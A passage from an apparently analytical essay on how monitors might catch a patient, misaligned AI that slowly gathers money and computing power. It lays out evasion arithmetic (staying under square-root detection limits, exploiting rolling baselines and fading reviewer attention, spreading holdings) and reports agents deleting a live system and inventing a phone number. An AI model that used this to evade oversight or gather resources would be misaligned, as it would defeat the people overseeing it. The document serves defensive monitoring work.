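Estimates of how long drains go unnoticed must include planted drains that nobody finds. Suppose a company plants 30 small drains for three months each and staff find three. The drains ran for a total of about 7.5 years, so staff find them at a rate of about 0.4 a year. If that rate stayed constant, staff would take about 1.7 years to find half of a large group of drains. But with only three discoveries, the 95% range for that time runs from about seven months to more than eight years. A useful exercise would need many more planted drains or a much longer run.

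The company could cover longer periods cheaply by adding artificial resource drains to a copy of several years of its records and running its monitors on the copy. This would measure how soon an alarm goes off but not how people respond.

The same exercise should count false alarms and the hours spent on them, because a team that finds every plant by investigating everything can't sustain that effort. Someone outside the monitoring team should choose the plants' sizes and starting dates at random, keep the list, and be able to stop any plant that causes trouble. No plant should contact strangers or touch another company's systems without consent.

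A good result would apply only to the kinds of activity that somebody thought to plant. The ROME researchers had not expected their model to mine cryptocurrency, so they would probably not have planted mining jobs.

OpenAI has started on part of this by adding decoys to its research systems, along with automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. It also says its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI already knew the details of that attack when it expanded the monitoring, so the claim doesn't show how the system would handle an unfamiliar one. If OpenAI published how many probes it ran, how large they were and how long staff took to stop each one, outsiders could begin to calculate a rate.

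## How long a patient AI could stay below the thresholds

A company that knew how often it detected drains of different sizes could begin to estimate how much a patient AI might gather by a given date, at a given chance of discovery, and whether that amount would matter. It would need to consider the amount, the chance of discovery and the usefulness together, because an AI might take a dollar a month for decades without gaining anything useful, or take a million dollars overnight and lose it the next morning.

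If the risk of discovery is the same every month, an AI with a 90% chance of going undetected for five years faces a risk of about 0.18% a month, or one in 570. The combined risk from every purchase, login and message in a month can't exceed that figure. To have the same chance of going undetected for ten years, the AI would have to halve its monthly risk.

### Unseen, or seen and accepted

Activity can go undiscovered because no monitor raises an alarm and nobody looks, or because somebody looks and takes it for ordinary business. As Bollinger and colleagues put it, an agent that wants to evade detection "needs only to look normal". The square-root law limits only how much activity can stay hidden in the noise, not how much people will accept as ordinary.

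The freight company's $40 server would appear on 60 monthly statements in five years. If the bookkeeper had an independent 1% chance of questioning it each time, she would have a 45% chance of questioning it at least once. But once she has accepted the charge, she accepts it the next month because she accepted it before. Sixty reviews by the same person may be little more likely to catch the charge than one, so it would help to have someone new read the statement occasionally.

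People may also accept AI systems holding far more resources. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that AI systems could drift away from human interests without any deliberate scheme, because companies, governments and individuals gain from relying on them. It also predicts growing incentives to use influence in one area, such as the economy, to gain it in others. In such a world, a misaligned AI could collect budgets and permissions just by accepting what people offered. The records would be accurate, and monitors would have no reason to raise an alarm.

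An AI that can't hope to overpower everyone else might prefer to make its gains openly anyway. It could trade, argue for its goals or ask for legal rights. A monitor would then need to know whether people could still take the resources back. In Bollinger and colleagues' story about a defence ministry, officials found the system hard to override because operations had come to depend on it. An institution could check for such dependence by running without its AI for a day and recording what stops.

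### Why patience might work

The rules that set thresholds were mostly written for large events, so a single rented server would take a thousand years to reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations. Monitors that compare each month with a recent average soon classify a steady drain as normal. Growth in lawful AI use makes both problems worse.

Suppose a company's agents spend $100,000 a month, with a typical variation of 2%, or $2,000. If this spending grows by 5% a month, it will reach about $1.9 million a month after five years, with a typical variation of $37,000. An unauthorised drain that starts at $1,000 a month and grows at the same rate will reach $18,700 a month. The drain is still half the typical variation, so it is no easier to see in any one month than it was at the start.

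Human oversight may also weaken as people come to rely on agents. An expert whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed predicted situations in which "AI just did things, and humans allowed them to". The paper cites a December 2025 incident at AWS, Amazon's cloud business. A coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. People noticed that decision because a service stopped working, but a slow accumulation of resources might not break anything.

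Even requiring a person to approve each action may not help much. Bollinger and colleagues cite reports that military officers approved the output of AI targeting systems in as little as 20 seconds.

Declining attention can make a patient agent much harder to catch. Suppose an agent makes one odd purchase a month, and its supervisor questions 10% of them. The chance that she questions none of them over five years is 0.2%. If the share she questions halves each year, that chance rises to 9%, and most of her chance of catching the agent comes in the first year, when she still distrusts it.

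### Why patience might fail

Keeping a resource for years exposes an AI to more people than acquiring it does. Cards expire, platforms change their terms, and hosting companies ask customers to confirm their details. Someone handles each of these events and may ask a question. The risk from human helpers also accumulates, since it depends on how many helpers there are and how long each one helps.

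An AI's upkeep may become cheaper. In the CRUX project, a collaboration that includes Princeton University and the UK AI Security Institute, an agent built and published an iPhone app for about $1,000. According to Bollinger and colleagues, the agent reorganised its work partway through, unprompted, to cut its running costs by 90%. Lower costs would reduce the amount an AI had to earn or take each month, but not the number of bills and renewals.

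The same project shows why old records are a danger to a patient AI. An agent made up a phone number instead of asking its operators for the right one, and nobody noticed until researchers analysed the logs. An AI that gets past today's monitors also has to get past every better tool that somebody later runs on the same records. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* predicts that AI companies will eventually have much stronger trusted models and tools that reveal a model's motivations, and will be able to use them to judge what an earlier AI did. So when an AI acts, it can't know how likely people are to eventually find out.

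This works only if the records still exist. Bollinger and colleagues found that the technical literature describes which traces agents can produce, but not how long those traces are kept.

A patient AI may also fall behind. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that systems that don't prioritise accumulating power are likely to lose influence to those that do. *Superintelligence 8* explains that Bostrom also measures an AI's abilities relative to others, counting an ability as a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined.

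Suppose the computing power of the AI's rivals triples every year, which means it grows 243-fold over five years. An AI whose holding grows 19-fold in that time ends up with about a thirteenth of its original share. To keep pace, it would have to grow by almost 10% a month, which is harder to hide. Falling behind is a serious problem for an AI that wants to dominate, but a much smaller one for an AI that only wants to keep running, because better methods would let the same server do more each year.

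### Would a misaligned AI wait?

In Bostrom's account, an AI prepares in secret until it is strong enough to act openly. Yampolskiy adds that a digital system without a natural lifespan can plan over periods that people would hardly consider. An AI that can be copied as a file could wait 30 years without aging, a delay that would use up a human embezzler's career.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines why a model might behave well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. The usual argument for doing so rests on three claims:

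1. The model cares about something beyond its current task, so it wants agents with the same goal to survive and have power in the future.
2. Good behaviour during training protects that goal from being changed too much.
3. The goal is then likely enough to gain enough power to make the plan worthwhile.

Carlsmith questions whether a model can protect its goal from training by behaving well. He imagines an altruist who agrees to stack bricks for a million years in return for billions to give away at the end. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain to make good stacking more likely. Carlsmith thinks the altruist would probably come to care about bricks. Training might change a model's goals in a similar way, because its goals and skills may be hard to separate.

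Carlsmith credits Katja Grace, an AI researcher, with a further objection. A model that behaves well so that it can later make paperclips performs just as well in training as one that behaves well so that it can later make staples, so nothing in the training keeps the goal fixed on paperclips. Carlsmith guesses that a model that knew this wouldn't bother to behave well. But it could still have reason to wait if its later goal stayed close enough to the original.

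Redwood Research casts doubt on the claim about future power, at least for early models. It argues that misaligned AIs with at most a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future should expect more capable models to replace them. Waiting would help such an AI only if a successor gained power and was willing to use it for the earlier AI's goals. In Redwood's illustrative story, a misaligned model in March 2028 finds security flaws but no opportunity worth the risk of getting caught. The company deploys a more capable successor nine months later.

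Redwood concludes that people could offer such an AI a deal. The developer would pay into a foundation that represented the AI's interests, and in return the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety work and disclose security flaws it knew about. A deal could produce evidence that no monitor had found. The main obstacle is that the AI would have to believe people would keep their promise.

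An AI may also have to stop waiting because somebody has found it out. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a fictional scenario in which a leading developer discovers that its best model is misaligned and tries to shut it down. It explores what might happen if the model fought back. Investigators should therefore assume that an AI's behaviour may change once it learns that they suspect it.

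Much of this disagreement depends on how fast an AI's prospects improve and how likely it is each year to be replaced or have its goal changed. Suppose an attempt to seize power has a 1% chance of success today, and that chance rises by one percentage point each year. If there is a 30% chance each year that the developer replaces or changes the model, the AI's best time to act is after about two years. If the yearly risk of replacement or change is 50%, waiting a year gains the AI nothing. If it is only 5%, as it might be for a copy that nobody is training, the best time is after about 18 years.

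These rates are invented, and a real system may not reason so carefully about its own future. Still, the calculation suggests that anyone monitoring for very slow accumulation should worry most about copies outside a developer's control. Models also seem unlikely to scheme perfectly from the start. If the tendency to scheme grows gradually across generations, people have a chance of catching it first in a model that hides it badly.

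### Five years under three assumptions

Suppose three AIs each gain $1,000 in the first month. The first takes money from a company whose monthly spending has a standard deviation of $1,000, and keeps its total within one standard deviation under the square-root law, which is $1,000 times the square root of the number of months. The second takes $1,000 from the same company every month. The third takes nothing more, but invests its $1,000 and earns 5% a month.

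| | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Passes $10,000 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root law | $3,500 | $7,700 | $11,000 | 100 months |
| Constant drain | $12,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 | 10 months |
| Reinvestment at 5% a month | $1,800 | $18,700 | $349,000 | 48 months |

The square-root result assumes that an auditor knows the normal level of spending well and adds up all the excess above it. The AI then has to take less each month, from at most $414 in the second month to at most $65 in the sixtieth. The total taken over five years would have to reach about $25,600 for the auditor to have a 95% chance of detecting the loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

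The same auditor would have those odds against the constant drain after 11 months. The drain can reach $60,000 only if nobody does this calculation or the baseline is wrong. For example, if the monitor compares each month with the average of the previous twelve, the visible excess adds up to about $6,500 over the first year and then disappears. The baseline matters more here than the size of the drain, although a much larger drain would trigger an alarm before the average caught up.

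After the first month, the company's records no longer affect how much the reinvesting AI accumulates, which depends almost entirely on the rate of return. At 2% a month, the $1,000 would grow to $3,300 in five years, and at 10% it would grow to $304,000. A return of 5% a month is about 80% a year, which few businesses keep up for long. At that rate, reinvestment would take nearly eight years to overtake the constant drain.

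No automatic threshold applies to a growing balance of this size, so detection would depend on somebody questioning the holding. If the chance of that is proportional to the size of the holding, about half of the five-year risk of detection falls in the last 14 months. A long early period without questions is therefore weak evidence that such growth isn't happening.

None of these totals would buy much. A highly active agent costs $2,300 a month, so they would pay for one for about three months under the square-root law, eight months with reinvestment and 26 months with the constant drain. Even the $60,000 would rent eight accelerators for only about four months. The AI would need $292,000 to cover that rent from a 5% monthly return. Growing at that rate, it would take nearly ten years to reach that sum from $1,000 and five years from $15,600.

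Starting with more makes a large difference. If the AI started with the eight accelerators and increased their number by 5% each month, it would have about 149 after five years, at a cost of $272,000 a month. That is still far below the roughly 750 chips at which the US export rule applies to certain foreign-owned customers, and the AI would need nearly eight years to reach that number. But a cloud provider's sales staff would know a customer with 149 accelerators, so at that size the AI would depend on looking like a successful company.

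### Do many small holdings help?

An AI that spreads its resources across several holdings can survive the loss of any one of them. This protects it less if investigators can trace one holding to the others.

In the earlier example, each of ten holdings had a 5% chance of discovery within five years, so the chance of at least one discovery was 40%. If the holdings have nothing in common, the AI will almost certainly keep most of them. If each one leads to all the others, the AI has a 40% chance of losing everything, compared with 5% if it had only one holding. If each discovery has a 50% chance of exposing each of the other holdings, the AI keeps between seven and eight of the ten on average, not counting further losses when investigators follow up the newly exposed holdings.

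Coordinating holdings tends to create these links. If each holding needs one payment and one login a month, ten holdings produce 1,200 records in five years, compared with 120 for a single holding. To keep track of its holdings, the AI also needs a list of accounts, keys and renewal dates that lasts from one session to the next, and anyone who finds that list can identify everything on it. An AI could avoid keeping a central list and avoid any contact between its holdings, but then it couldn't easily renew them, move money between them or use them together.

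Some resources are also hard to divide. Eight accelerators in one server can run a large model because they exchange data very quickly, but they would be far too slow if spread across eight providers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that AI chips are easier to account for than other AI resources, such as training data, because they are relatively specialised and bulky. A monitor should therefore expect any hedging to consist mostly of money, accounts and stored files, with computing power in fewer and larger holdings.

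Resources that an AI keeps for an unknown future need can also be detected because they will be idle most of the time while somebody keeps paying for them. A company can list every server, account and subscription that costs money each month and that nobody has used for 90 days. Most will be things that employees forgot to cancel, so the review would probably pay for itself even if it never found an AI's reserve.

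### How to shorten the safe period

A cumulative limit works against all three kinds of growth in the table. If a person has to review an agent's spending once its lifetime total passes $10,000, the review comes after 10 months for the constant drain and after 48 months for the reinvesting AI, provided the company can see the investments. Under the square-root law, the review comes after more than eight years, but the AI has had little to spend in that time. The limit should apply to a project or an accountable owner, because otherwise each new agent would start from zero. Honest agents will also reach the limit, and if 50 of them do so each year, someone has to do about one review a week.

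A fixed baseline keeps a gradual drain on resources from being treated as normal. Bollinger and colleagues recommend setting baselines when an institution deploys a system and tracking changes continuously, as health authorities do with disease. They consider occasional audits insufficient because gradual accumulation appears as a trend, which a single snapshot can miss. To allow for legitimate growth, a company can require a named person to approve any change to the baseline for a specific reason, such as a new project that needs $5,000 a month. Unexplained growth then continues to count as excess.

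If a company keeps its logs for longer, it has more chances to find an old act with better tools. Suppose it searches its stored records once a year, and each search has an independent 20% chance of recognising an AI's first purchase. If the company deletes records after a year, only one search covers the purchase, so the chance of finding it is 20%. If it keeps them for five years, five searches cover the purchase and the chance rises to 67%. The searches are independent only if the tools or the questions change, so running the same program five times would add little.

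Repeating identity checks makes an AI depend on its human helpers for longer. A person who posed as an account's owner five years ago may since have moved, lost interest or become frightened. If a fifth of the remaining helpers stop cooperating each year, about a third will be left after five years. An AI whose account needs yearly confirmation would probably have to recruit someone new by then, and that person might report it. At each renewal, as after an alarm, asking the owner what the account is for would probably reveal more than checking the same papers again.
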